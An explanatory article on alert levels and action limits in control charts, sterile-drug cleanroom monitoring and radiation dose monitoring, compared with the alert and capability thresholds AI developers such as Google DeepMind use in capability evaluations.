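# Alert and Action Limits in Process Monitoring and Radiation Protection as Models for AI Warning Levels

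## Alert levels, action limits and AI warning thresholds explained

An alert level and an action limit are two values that an organisation sets in advance for something it measures repeatedly. When a reading exceeds the alert level, the lower of the two, staff look more closely but need not correct anything. When a reading exceeds the action limit, they must investigate and make any necessary correction. Suppose a machine fills vials with 10 ml of a drug. An operator measures one vial an hour, and the plant has set its alert level at 10.10 ml and its action limit at 10.15 ml. On Monday a vial holds 10.11 ml. The operator immediately measures another, gets 10.03 ml, makes a note and lets the machine run. On Thursday a vial holds 10.17 ml. The operator stops the machine, and a mechanic finds a worn valve and replaces it. Both high readings are excursions, meaning results above either level.

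Factories, drug plants and employers of radiation workers use schemes like this. Some AI developers have begun to do something similar, setting a warning level somewhat below the point at which they think a model could help cause severe harm.

### Control charts, cleanrooms and radiation doses

The vial machine's two values come from a control chart, a graph on which a manufacturer plots a weight, a diameter or the share of faulty items over time. According to ISO's *Control charts* (2023), an international standard, Walter Shewhart developed the method in 1924. It separates two sorts of variation. Some comes from many small causes that are always present and hard to pick out. The rest has an assignable cause, such as a broken tool or uneven material, which staff can in principle find and remove. The manufacturer uses the process's own record to compute how widely readings scatter when only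 the small causes are at work. It then draws control limits on either side of the average, usually at three standard deviations (a common measure of scatter). These serve as action limits. Some users add lines at two standard deviations, which ISO calls warning limits and which serve as alert levels. The method is meant mainly to prevent economic harm, since a factory that only inspects finished goods discovers the bad ones after it has paid to make them.

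A control limit is easy to confuse with a specification limit, which is a bound that the product or the law requires regardless of how the process usually behaves. Suppose the specification for the vials allows anything from 9.70 to 10.30 ml. Thursday's vial, at 10.17 ml, could still be sold. It mattered because this machine, whose readings have a standard deviation of 0.05 ml, hardly ever produces such a vial unless something has changed. Suppose instead that an older machine's vials have always varied between about 9.5 and 10.5 ml. That machine is in statistical control, but it regularly produces vials outside the specification. Replacing one worn part will not help, because the variation comes from causes built into the process, and removing them may mean redesigning it. ISO therefore recommends checking first whether the process is stable, and only then whether it can meet the customer's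 requirements. The standard permits charts built around values specified beforehand, but advises choosing values compatible with the process's actual variation.

Makers of injections and other sterile medicines face a more direct danger, because contamination can infect the patient. They fill their products in cleanrooms, where filtered air keeps dust and microbes down. To check for microbes, staff draw air over plates of growth medium, leave open plates near the work and press others against surfaces and gloves. They incubate the plates for some days, and a technician then counts the visible colonies. In the European Union, regulators publish maximum action limits for each grade of room in Annex 1 of the guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). The manufacturer sets its own alert levels, largely from earlier counts. *Can sterile drug manufacturers implement EU GMP Annex 1 requirements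 before August*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the guidelines as the minimum that manufacturers must meet, although an authority can accept another approach if the company justifies it with scientific reasoning and data.

Employers in nuclear power, medicine and uranium mining monitor people as well as places. Workers wear dosimeters, which register radiation from outside the body, and those who might inhale or swallow radioactive material undergo measurements of what has got in. The unit is the millisievert (mSv), which weights the radiation by its likely effect on health, and the main harm that employers want to prevent at these doses is cancer later in life. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, describes three values that matter here:

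- The dose limit is the legal maximum. For adult workers the international standard is 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year.
- The investigation level is the dose, intake or contamination at or above which someone must investigate. The employer's management normally sets it, and the agency's example is 5 mSv from a year's intakes.
- The recording level, which the regulator specifies, is the value at or above which a result must go into the worker's exposure record. The example is 1 mSv from a year's intakes.

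Radiation protection uses these terms differently from drug manufacturing. ICRPaedia's *Threshold level*, a glossary entry drawn from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, defines recording and investigation levels as values above which people should take a specified action or decision. An investigation level requires an inquiry, as a drug plant's action limit does, even though it is well below the legal maximum. "Action level" does not have the meaning drug makers give it. According to UNSW Embryology's *Radiation terms*, a workplace that consistently exceeds an occupational action level should come under a radiation protection programme.

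### Capability tests and capability thresholds

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, including things its developer would not want anyone to do with it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives a typical example. To judge how much the model might reduce the cost of a major cyberattack, the company gave it hacking challenges at the level of an experienced professional. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set, but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. For biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, the testers used multiple-choice and open questions, and experts tried to get more help from the model than an internet search offers.

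Scores like these depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. Dosimeter readings also have errors, but they do not depend on this kind of effort. Outsiders may work harder on a model than its testers did, so Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to testing with added tools and computing, to cover the systems that people will probably build from the model.

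A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer considers severe harm possible without added safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts twelve developers with published policies of this kind in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares several ways to set thresholds. The computing power used in training is simple to measure but a poor guide to danger, because a small model may turn out to be harmful and a large one benign. An estimate of the probability and size of harm would be the best guide, but AI has little of the historical data that aviation regulators use for their estimates. Most developers have settled on capability, which is a better guide than computing power and easier to estimate than risk.

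Such a threshold is more like a specification limit than a control limit, because developers derive it from the ways a model might cause harm, not from earlier models' scores. It is much vaguer than 10.30 ml, however. A model reaches Google DeepMind's first cyber threshold when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. No number of solved challenges is equivalent to that, so experts have to judge what 11 out of 12 implies. The definitions also change, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of the company's framework between May 2024 and April 2026.

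A developer would want a warning below the threshold mainly because safeguards take time to prepare. The Frontier Model Forum notes that severe risks may demand considerable resources and lead time before a developer deploys a model. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes firms adding safeguards once a model has reached a threshold. A firm that starts building them only then may have to hold the model back until they are ready, though restricted release is one of the options in any case. On September 30, 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being because of safety concerns, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

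Another reason is that testers can underestimate a model's capabilities. A developer who waits for proof that a model has reached the threshold may get it only when an attacker misuses the model. Google DeepMind leaves a margin for this uncertainty by applying safeguards if its staff cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold.

In the company's cyber results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the first models to reach the alert threshold, the AI counterpart of an alert level. Staff then confirmed that it had not reached the higher capability threshold. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had also reached the alert threshold but not the capability threshold, and the company kept safeguards in place as a precaution.

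### Three meanings of a lower level

A reading above the lower level can mean that it is unusual for this process, that it is a sizeable share of a fixed limit, or that the limit may be reached before the next check. The practices differ in which of these meanings they mainly use.

| Practice | Lower level | Higher level | What a reading above the lower level means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control charts | Warning limit, from past scatter | Control limit, from past scatter | Unusual for this process |
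| Cleanroom monitoring | Alert level, largely from the plant's earlier counts | Action limit, no higher than the regulator's maximum | Unusual for this room |
| Dose monitoring | Investigation level, often a fraction of the dose limit | Dose limit, from law | A sizeable share of the limit |
| AI capability evaluation at Google DeepMind | Alert threshold | Capability threshold | The threshold may be reached before the next assessment |

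An unusual reading may be far from a harmful one, and it may have no cause worth finding. If readings follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about one in 22 from a healthy process falls outside two standard deviations by chance, so the vial operator was right to measure again before adjusting the machine. ISO describes such a reading as a possible warning of an impending loss of control, but the warning line is based only on the scatter of past readings and is not a forecast. Its calculation does not include how fast the process is drifting or how long it will be until the next sample.

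Dose monitoring measures how much of an allowed dose a worker has used. The IAEA's example of an investigation level, 5 mSv a year, is a quarter of the allowed annual average of 20 mSv. For an employer who checks intakes monthly, it comes to about 0.42 mSv a check. Suppose one worker usually takes in 0.05 mSv a month but takes in 0.25 mSv one month. A control chart would very probably flag that reading because it is five times the normal figure, but it is below the investigation level. If a second worker takes in 0.6 mSv every month, each reading calls for an investigation even though none is unusual for that worker.

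Practice is less clear-cut than the example, because the IAEA's guidance on investigation levels also includes two ideas that belong with the control chart. It wants managers to consider the expected readings and their variability when they choose a level, and it suggests that a level for surface contamination can reveal worsening conditions in a workplace. The guidance also covers future doses, but only after a reading has exceeded the level. Investigators should then ask how likely doses are to exceed the limits under current working conditions.

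AI alert thresholds are based on a forecast. Google DeepMind designs its alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach a capability threshold before the company's next full assessment. Its "tracked capability levels" are also lower than the main thresholds, but they mark significant risks in their own right. The gap between an alert threshold and the capability threshold above it is the safety buffer, which has to cover any progress made between one full assessment and the next. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release and reassesses later versions only if they have changed enough to undermine its earlier case that the risk was acceptable, so the interval between assessments follows no fixed schedule. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold.

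Suppose, for simplicity, that a capability threshold corresponded to a score of 75 on some test. If scores rise by 10 points between assessments, the alert threshold can be as high as 65, and a model that scores 60 may not have reached it. If scores rise by 20 points, the alert threshold should be 55 or lower, and the same model has already passed it. By contrast, a worker's dose of 0.6 mSv is the same share of the dose limit however fast doses are rising.

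## Setting limits from a process's own variation: control charts

Around 1920 the Western Electric Company, an American maker of telephone equipment, learned that repeatedly correcting a process can make it more variable. Eisenhart (2008), in *Shewhart, Walter Andrew*, traces the control chart to this discovery. Suppose the operator of the vial machine aims at 10.00 ml and, after every vial, moves the setting to cancel the last error. If a vial is 0.06 ml too full by chance, the operator lowers the setting by 0.06 ml, although the machine was on target. The next vial has its own chance error plus a needless correction of the same typical size. Because the two are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the fills rises by a factor of √2, from 0.05 to 0.07 ml.

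An operator who never corrects anything, however, will miss a worn valve. Western Electric gave Shewhart, a physicist on its staff, the problem of telling the two situations apart. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931) called a process controlled when past experience allows people to predict, at least within limits, how it will vary. His example was handwriting. Nobody can write a row of identical a's, but each person's a's vary within their own range, which makes them recognisable. Shewhart called the many small causes of this kind of variation chance causes, and causes such as the worn valve assignable causes. Textbooks now often call the first kind common causes and the second special causes.

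### Building a chart from past readings

The textbook chapter *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* recounts a science project by eleven-year-old Patrick Nolan, who recorded when his school bus arrived each morning and anything unusual that happened. Anyone can rebuild the control chart from his 26 arrival times.

1. Put the readings in time order. Patrick's start at 15 minutes past eight and end at 21.5 minutes past.
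2. Calculate the average, which is 18.9 minutes past eight.
3. Estimate the spread from neighbouring readings. From one morning to the next, the arrival time changed by 3.18 minutes on average. Dividing that by 1.128, the conversion factor for pairs of normally distributed readings, gives a standard deviation of 2.82 minutes.
4. Draw limits three standard deviations on either side of the average, at 10.4 and 27.4 minutes.
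5. Investigate any reading outside them. Two mornings, at 28 and 27.5 minutes, were above the upper limit. According to Patrick's notes, the door opener had broken on one of them and the bus had a new driver on the other.
6. Remove a reading if its cause is clear and preventable, then recalculate. Without those two mornings the average falls to 18.2 minutes, the standard deviation to 2.1 and the upper limit to 24.5.
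7. Compare each new reading with the final limits.

The third step uses differences between neighbouring times because unusual readings inflate the standard deviation of the whole series. The standard deviation of all 26 times is 3.36 minutes, which puts the upper limit at 29.0, and both late mornings then fall inside it. A disruption affects only the few differences next to it, so it inflates an estimate based on differences less. Shewhart met the same problem in 204 measurements of electrical insulation. The whole series gave a standard deviation of 465, but groups of four consecutive measurements gave 328. The chart based on the groups showed that something was disturbing the process, and engineers found the causes and removed them.

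Authorities disagree about what to do with an outlying reading that nobody can explain. The textbook chapter describes a manufacturer that measured the electrical resistance of coils, five at a time. Investigators traced one outlying average to an oven at the wrong temperature and another to the wrong die, but they found no reason for a third. The chapter's next step is to drop that one too and collect more data. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Statistical Process Control (SPC)*, a set of lecture notes, would keep it and treat the signal as a false alarm. Keeping it seems safer, because a stable process produces an extreme reading now and then, and deleting every one makes the limits too narrow. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, also warn that removing valid data biases the estimates.

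The textbook chapter recommends at least 25 groups of four or five readings. Even that leaves some error in the limits, and Zwetsloot and colleagues note that a chart performs as theory predicts only after an impractically large number of baseline readings. Shewhart was willing to start with as few as two groups of four. He estimated that this might raise the rate of false signals from about 3 in 1,000 to perhaps 5 in 100, and thought the protection justified the extra searches for causes. An AI developer with results from five or six models is in a similar position, but its scores are also rising, so it has no stable period to learn from.

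The readings must also be independent of one another. If each one tends to resemble the last, as temperatures taken a minute apart do, the differences between neighbouring readings are too small and the limits come out too narrow. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise modelling that dependence first, then charting the differences between the readings and the model's predictions. They also recommend checking regularly whether the baseline still fits, because equipment wears and operating conditions change.

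### Why Shewhart chose three standard deviations

Shewhart set his limits on economic grounds. If P is the chance that a reading from an unchanged process falls within the limits, staff will look for trouble that does not exist about (1 − P) × N times in N readings. Wider limits reduce these wasted searches but let more real trouble go undetected, so the most economical P is the one that minimizes the combined cost. Shewhart accepted that this value would differ between products and could not be calculated exactly, so he looked for a single multiple of the standard deviation that would work for nearly all of them. He chose three because experience showed it to be economically acceptable.

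By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/t² of readings can be more than t standard deviations from the average, whatever the shape of their distribution. For t = 3, that is one ninth, or 11%. This bound is loose for normally distributed readings, of which only 0.27% fall that far from the average.

In 1935 the British Standards Institution used probability to set its limits instead. According to Eisenhart, it put each action limit where an undisturbed process would exceed it once in 1,000 readings. This makes little difference for a normal distribution, since SQC Online's *About Control Charts* gives the British limits as 3.09 standard deviations, close to Shewhart's three. The two methods differ more for skewed measurements, such as the number of defects in a length of cable, because their long upper tail crosses a limit of three standard deviations more than once in 1,000 readings. Shewhart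 still kept to three standard deviations, partly because calculating them doesn't require assuming a particular distribution.

Statisticians still disagree about whether three-sigma limits suit skewed data. Wheeler, in *Foundations of Shewhart's Charts*, calls them action limits, not probability limits, and considers them unaffected by the shape of the data. Zwetsloot and colleagues agree that they suit data close to normal, but for clearly skewed data they prefer limits at chosen percentiles of the distribution, because a three-sigma lower limit may be almost useless for detecting a fall, or may not exist. Microbe counts, most of which are zero, are an extreme case and need their own limits.

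### How long a shift goes unnoticed

The usual measure of a chart's performance is the average run length, the mean number of readings until a monitoring rule signals. It should be long while the process is stable and short once something has changed. When the rule is applied to each reading separately, the average run length is 1/p, where p is the chance that a reading falls outside the limits.

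*Simulation Study of Average Run Lengths in Statistical Process Control* (Durtka, 2018) gives the calculation for normal data. For an undisturbed process p is 0.0027, so a false signal comes about once in 370 readings. If the vial machine's average rises by one standard deviation, from 10.00 to 10.05 ml, the upper limit of 10.15 ml is only two standard deviations away, and a reading exceeds it with probability 0.02275. The lower limit, now four standard deviations away, adds 0.00003. The average run length is then 1/0.02278, or about 44 readings. If the operator measures one vial an hour, the machine overfills for nearly two days on average before the chart signals.

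Detection is less dependable than the average suggests. There is a 36% chance that the operator will have seen no signal after 44 readings, and it takes about 130 readings to be 95% sure of one. A healthy machine also has roughly a one-in-four chance of producing a false signal within its first 100 readings, although the average wait for one is 370 readings.

Limits at two standard deviations would detect the same slip in about six readings, but they would give a false signal once in 22 readings. The better choice depends on the costs of overfilling and false searches. If the machine slips by 0.05 ml about once in 1,000 hours, the narrower limits cause about 43 more false searches in that time than the wider ones and prevent about 38 hours of overfilling. They are worth using only if an hour of overfilling costs more than about 1.1 times as much as a false search. If the machine slips once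 in 10,000 hours, an hour of overfilling must cost more than about 11 times as much. Anyone who sets a warning level can do this calculation with rough costs. When a missed change could be catastrophic, the calculation may favour limits much tighter than Shewhart's.

Missing a shift can also do almost no harm. In Maghsoodloo's example, a factory makes piston rings with a specified diameter of 73.95 to 74.05 mm, and the control limits for the average of five rings are 73.988 and 74.015 mm. If the true average rose to the upper control limit, only about 2 rings in 10,000 would be too large to sell. Zwetsloot and colleagues suggest wider limits for processes whose normal variation stays this far within the specification, because a change can be statistically clear and still not matter.

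Taking more measurements at a time also shortens the delay. If the operator measures four vials an hour and plots their average, chance errors partly cancel and the standard deviation of the plotted points is halved. The 0.05 ml slip is now two standard deviations instead of one, and the chart gives a signal after about six hours, or about 25 measured vials, instead of 44 hours. The false-signal rate per plotted point stays the same.

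A run length is a number of readings, so the delay in calendar time depends on how often readings are taken. A developer that ran one full capability assessment every three months would take 11 years to collect 44 readings.

### Warning lines and run rules

The British standard of 1935 introduced a pair of warning limits inside its action limits. An undisturbed process exceeds each warning limit once in 40 readings, so if the readings are normally distributed, the limits lie 1.96 standard deviations from the mean. According to Eisenhart, they were meant to help staff notice the onset of trouble. One reading beyond a warning limit meant little, but several in a row were a sign that the process was out of control. In 1955 the British statistician E. S. Page analysed charts of this kind, on which either a single point beyond an action limit or a cluster of points beyond a warning limit calls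 for action.

The best-known version is the two-of-three rule, one of a set named after Western Electric. The operator looks for trouble if two of the last three readings are more than two standard deviations from the average on the same side. On the vial machine, readings of 10.11, 10.04 and 10.12 ml would trigger the rule, although none reaches 10.15. Shewhart himself used no warning lines, and in 1941 he recommended looking for patterns in the points instead, such as seven in a row above the average.

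A rule that depends on several readings has no simple 1/p formula, because the next reading means something different after a high one. Champ and Woodall (1987), in *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules*, solved this with Markov chains, which describe a chart by the state that its recent points have left it in. The method is easiest to follow for a rule that needs two successive readings beyond the same line. Let p be the chance of a reading above the upper line, and also of one below the lower line. Let A be the expected wait from a fresh start, and B the expected wait when the last reading was beyond a line. Then:

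- A = 1 + (1 − 2p)A + 2pB
- B = 1 + (1 − 2p)A + pB

Each equation counts the next reading and adds the expected wait after it. The second equation has only one pB because a reading beyond the same line as the previous one ends the wait. Solving the two equations gives A = (1 + p)/(2p²). With lines at two standard deviations, p is 0.02275, and a false signal occurs about once every 990 readings.

The first four rows of the table give Champ and Woodall's results for the Western Electric rules, as reproduced in Knoth's *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules*. The last row comes from Klein's *Two Alternatives to the Shewhart X Control Chart*.

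| Rule for a signal | No shift | Shift of 1 standard deviation | Shift of 2 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading beyond 3 standard deviations | 370 | 44 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| The same, or two of three beyond 2 | 225 | 20 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| The same, or four of five beyond 1 | 166 | 13 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| The same, or eight in a row on one side of the average | 153 | 15 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Two of three beyond 1.93, used alone | 370 | 23 | 4.3 | 2.4 |

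*Mean number of readings before a signal, for normally distributed data.*

Adding the two-of-three rule more than halves the time needed to detect a shift of one standard deviation, but it makes false signals about 1.6 times as frequent. They become more frequent still when a factory uses all four rules together. Analyse-it's *Shewhart control chart rules* gives one false signal in 91.75 readings for this combination, and Klein gives one in 92. With hourly readings, that is one false signal about every four days, instead of every fifteen with the three-sigma rule alone.

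Part of the gain in the second row comes from signalling more often. Klein's version removes that advantage by dropping the three-sigma limits, keeping only a two-of-three rule and moving its lines to 1.93 standard deviations, where false signals are as rare as on Shewhart's chart. It still detects a one-sigma shift in 23 readings instead of 44, so a cluster of moderately high readings contains information that a three-sigma limit misses. However, Klein's rule is slower to detect large shifts. After a shift of five standard deviations, Shewhart's chart almost always signals at the first reading, while Klein's rule needs at least two. If the process is dangerous and the wait between readings is long, that delay could matter more than faster detection of small shifts. This is a good reason to keep an outer limit that a single reading can trigger.

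All these figures assume normal data. Durtka simulated the three-sigma chart with the two-of-three rule for other distributions, using 1,000 runs for each case. For a process on target, the average run length was 225 readings with normal data, 386 with a flat distribution and 123 with a long-tailed one. With a skewed distribution, signals were slightly rarer after a small downward shift than with no shift. Wheeler may be right that three-sigma limits remain serviceable whatever the distribution, but a designer who promises management a particular false alarm rate has to check the distribution first.

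Engineers do not always object to extra alarms. Klein describes a factory where staff found three additional rules awkward to operate and replaced them with one that signals when two successive readings fall beyond 1.5 standard deviations. The engineers chose this limit to match the old rules' average run length of about 92, and they did not report the frequent false signals as a problem.

### CUSUM and EWMA charts for small shifts

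A three-sigma limit takes no account of earlier readings. If twenty vials in a row hold 10.06 ml, the chart gives no signal because none exceeds the 10.15 ml limit, even though the machine's average fill has obviously shifted. Run rules use some of the earlier readings, and two later designs use them more fully.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which Page proposed in 1954, keeps a running total of how far readings exceed a reference value. To watch for a slip from 10.00 to 10.05 ml, the operator might subtract 10.025 from every reading and add the result to the total, resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. Before the slip, the average step is −0.025 ml, so the total keeps returning to zero. After the slip, the average step is +0.025 ml, so the total reaches a signal level of 0.25 ml in about ten readings. The designer must choose in advance what size of shift to catch,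 because the amount to subtract depends on it.

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is simpler to understand. Each new value blends the latest reading with the previous value, for example a quarter of the reading and three quarters of the previous value, so a reading counts for less as it ages. Because blending smooths out chance errors, the limits can be much closer to the process average. On the vial machine, a typical design puts the upper limit at about 10.055 ml. According to figures Klein cites, this design gives a false signal once in 370 readings, as Shewhart's chart does, but detects a shift of one standard deviation in 10 readings instead of 44. It takes 41 readings to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, while Klein's own two-of-three chart takes 101.

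Neither CUSUM nor EWMA charts fully replace Shewhart's chart. Zwetsloot and colleagues find Shewhart's chart more effective for large shifts and for isolated outliers, which a running average dilutes, and they support using it together with one of the other two. Klein noted in 2000 that few industries outside chemicals had adopted CUSUM and EWMA charts, perhaps because the calculations seemed too complex for the shop floor. For a developer who has few readings and fears a slow build-up, these charts make better use of the data than a series of separate pass-or-fail checks. However, they too measure departures from a fixed baseline, so the baseline needs to be adjusted upward over time if the process is expected to rise.

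### Do warning lines encourage tampering?

In *Do Process Behavior Charts Need Warning Limits?*, Wheeler (2023) objects to lines at two standard deviations. He compares them to the 95% confidence intervals taught in introductory statistics courses. Such an interval is calculated once to describe something that doesn't change, such as a finished batch, whereas a chart follows a continuing process. An error rate of 5% may be tolerable in a single analysis, but on a chart it produces a false alarm about once every twenty readings. In a passage quoted by a reader beneath the article, Wheeler puts the probability that a point reflects a real change at about 90% if it lies beyond three standard deviations, but only about 60% if it lies between two and three.

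Those percentages depend on how often the process really changes, and a single warning is weaker evidence of a change when changes are rare. The figures above apply when the process is off by two standard deviations for about one reading in six. If it is off by that much for only one reading in a hundred, the probability of a real shift falls to about 37% for a reading beyond the outer limit and 7% for one between the lines.

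Other readers of the article used the usual term for this objection, tampering, which means adjusting a process that has not changed. One of them, Rip Stauffer, recalled a seminar at which Wheeler dropped beads through a funnel. Whenever a bead landed near a specification limit, the engineers asked Wheeler to move the funnel away from the limit. When he uncovered the board, the beads had spread out significantly more than before. Western Electric had discovered the same effect about seventy years earlier.

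The objection is strong against adjusting the machine at every warning, but much weaker if the warning leads only to another measurement. Measuring another vial does not change the machine's setting, so it cannot make the fills more variable. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that even a full signal may call for no more than closer attention, depending on the response plan.

It can also help the chart detect a shift sooner. Suppose that when an hourly reading is between two and three standard deviations from the average, the vial operator immediately takes a second, and stops the machine only if that one is also beyond two on the same side. On a healthy machine, this means checking one extra vial about every 23 hours, and a needless stop about every 270 hours instead of every 370. But if the average shifts by one standard deviation, the operator finds out in about 23 hours, half the time it would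 take with the three-sigma limits alone.

A second reading is a useful check only if its error is independent of the first reading's error. If a badly calibrated gauge produced the first high reading, it will probably produce another, and the operator will stop a machine that is working properly. An AI developer who repeats a capability test with the same weak prompts faces the opposite risk, because the second score will be too low for the same reason as the first. For the second test to be useful, the developer would have to change the elicitation as well as repeat the test.

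## Setting limits on rare counts: microbes in sterile drug plants

The vial machine's operator gets a reading close to 10 ml every hour, while a microbiologist who checks the air around the machine usually counts zero colonies. Now and then a plate grows one colony, and very occasionally several. Limits at two and three standard deviations work badly on counts like these, but the plant still has to decide how many colonies call for a closer look and how many for an investigation.

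The counts matter most for drugs that the manufacturer cannot sterilise in the sealed vial. In aseptic processing, staff sterilise the drug, the vials and the stoppers separately and bring them together in a cleanroom, so no later step kills a microbe that falls into an open vial. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Sterile Drug Products Produced by Aseptic Processing* (2004), nearly all the drugs that companies recalled between 1980 and 2000 over contamination or doubts about sterility were made this way.

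### What plants sample and the limits regulators set

Staff leave open plates, called settle plates, near the work for up to four hours to catch microbes. They also sample the air with a pump, which often draws a cubic metre over a plate. They press contact plates against flat surfaces and swab irregular ones. *Leveraging whole-genome sequencing for microbial contamination tracking and risk assessment* describes the schedule at a plant in Shanghai in 2022 and 2023. In the two cleanest grades of room, staff changed the settle plates every four hours and sampled the air and hard surfaces every shift.

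Each colony that appears counts as one colony-forming unit, whether it grew from a single cell or a clump. Because incubation takes days, the vials have long since left the filling line by the time a technician counts it. Electronic particle counters give a result at once, but they cannot show whether a particle carries bacteria, as USP's *Microbiological Control and Monitoring of Aseptic Processing Environments* points out. (USP, the United States Pharmacopeia, publishes quality standards for medicines.)

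The European Union divides cleanrooms into four grades. Vials stand open only in grade A, and grade B is the room around it. Less critical work, such as preparing solutions or handling washed components, takes place in grades C and D. GMP Publishing's *EC* (2022) gives 25 August 2023 as the date on which most of the current Annex 1 took effect. Its maximum action limits are:

| Grade | Particles of 0.5 µm or larger per m³, during work | Colonies per m³ of air | Colonies per settle plate, 4 hours | Colonies per contact plate | Colonies per glove |
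|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,520 | No growth | No growth | No growth | No growth |
| B | 352,000 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 3,520,000 | 100 | 50 | 25 | – |
| D | Set by the plant | 200 | 100 | 50 | – |

The previous version of Annex 1 limited grade A to an average of less than one colony, so a plant could offset one contaminated plate with many blank ones. Now any growth in grade A should lead to an investigation, so misreading a single plate is a serious error. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Microbial Colony Analysis*, mistaking a scratch or bubble for a colony may set off a needless investigation, while missing a colony may leave real contamination undetected.

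The FDA recommends similar limits. For the room next to the filling line, they are 10 colonies per cubic metre of air and 5 per settle plate, the same as for grade B. For the filling area the figure is 1, though the FDA notes that samples there should normally grow nothing. A plant may find other values appropriate to its operation or method of analysis.

Annex 1 and the FDA define the two levels in nearly the same way, although the FDA calls the higher one an action level. Under Annex 1, a plant can base its alert level on a single high count, repeated events or an adverse trend.

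### How a plant sets its own alert levels

Under Annex 1, a manufacturer should base its first alert levels on its qualification tests, which show how clean a room stays before routine production begins, and review the levels as routine data accumulate. The FDA suggests also considering similar operations and media fills, which are trial runs with growth medium in place of the drug. *Points to Consider When Designing an Environmental Monitoring Trending Program*, in American Pharmaceutical Review, reports that new plants often start with alert levels at half the recommended action limit, and advises calculating the levels statistically once there are enough data.

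Suppose a plant opens a grade C room, where the maximum for a settle plate is 50 colonies, and sets its first alert level at 25. Over the next year, staff expose 400 plates during normal work, of which 380 grow four colonies or fewer and 396 grow nine or fewer. The plant could then lower its alert level to 4, which about one plate in 20 would exceed. Annex 1 allows limits stricter than the maximum, so the plant could also lower its action limit to 9, which about one plate in 100 would exceed. A plate with 20 colonies would have been below both original levels, but it would now lead to an investigation.

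Levels calculated this way are looser in dirtier rooms. If one plate in 20 grew more than 40 colonies, the same method would set the alert level at 40. If counts rose gradually and the plant recalculated every year, the alert level would rise too. The regulator's maximum is fixed, so it limits how far a plant's standards can slip.

### Why two and three standard deviations do not suit sparse counts

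In a cleaner room, plates might grow 0.1 colonies on average, or one colony for every ten plates. If microbes land independently and at a steady rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The usual recipe then gives:

- a standard deviation of √0.1, or 0.32 colonies;
- an alert level of one colony, the first whole number above 0.1 + 2 × 0.32 = 0.73;
- an action limit of two colonies, the first whole number above 0.1 + 3 × 0.32 = 1.05.

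About 9.5% of plates reach the alert level by chance, and 0.5% reach the action limit. For normally distributed readings, the figures would be 2.3% and 0.13%. A plant that reads 200 plates a week would get about 19 alerts and one result at the action limit, even if nothing had changed.

Each of those alerts is weak evidence that the room has become dirtier. If the average doubled to 0.2 colonies per plate, the share of plates reaching the alert level would only about double, from 9.5% to 18%.

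The levels can also change for trivial reasons. Suppose the plant calculates them from a year's data on 500 plates. If those plates grew 46 colonies, the mean plus three standard deviations is 1.002, and the action limit is two colonies. If they grew 45, the result is 0.99, and the action limit falls to one colony, the same as the alert level. One fewer colony therefore raises the share of plates that reach the action limit from 0.4% to 8.6%.

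The FDA defines an action level as one that triggers an investigation "when exceeded", but elsewhere asks for a more thorough investigation of a result "at the action level". The difference hardly matters for fill volumes, but in this room 9.5% of plates grow at least one colony and only 0.5% grow more than one. A plant that adopts a limit of one therefore has to state whether a single colony triggers an investigation or whether it takes two.

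The recipe works much better on large counts. With a steady average of 25 colonies, the standard deviation is 5 and the two levels are 35 and 40. About 2% of plates exceed the first level by chance alone, and 0.2% exceed the second. Cleanroom Technology's *How to analyse limit breaches* reserves the method for data that include high counts and follow a normal distribution.

### Models for counts that are mostly zero

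Real counts usually don't fit a Poisson distribution well. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Environmental Monitoring*, report that cleanroom data often contain more zeros and vary more widely than the distribution predicts, because the samples come from differing conditions. For example, a quiet shift and a shift on which the filling machine keeps jamming may have quite different average counts.

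The table compares three rooms that all average 0.1 colonies per plate. The first has Poisson counts with a constant mean. In the second, the average is 0.05 on 19 shifts out of 20 and 1.05 on the other. The third follows a negative binomial distribution, a common model for clustered counts. Its variance is m + m²/k, where m is the mean and a smaller k means more clustering. Here m and k are both 0.1, so the variance is twice the mean.

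| Room | Plates with at least 1 colony | At least 2 | At least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rate (Poisson) | 9.5% | 0.47% | 0.015% |
| One bad shift in 20 | 7.9% | 1.5% | 0.45% |
| Negative binomial | 6.7% | 2.0% | 0.75% |

If a plant wants no more than one plate in 100 to reach the action limit, it needs a limit of two colonies in the first room and three in the other two. A Poisson calculation would give two in every room, and three or four times as many plates as the plant expected would then reach the limit in the second and third rooms. In *Comparison of Different Calculation Approaches for Defining Microbiological Control Levels*, Gordon, Goverde and colleagues (2015) tested several methods on real microbial counts and also found that the Poisson distribution generally set the level too low. It predicted later results poorly, and the normal distribution was unsuitable as well.

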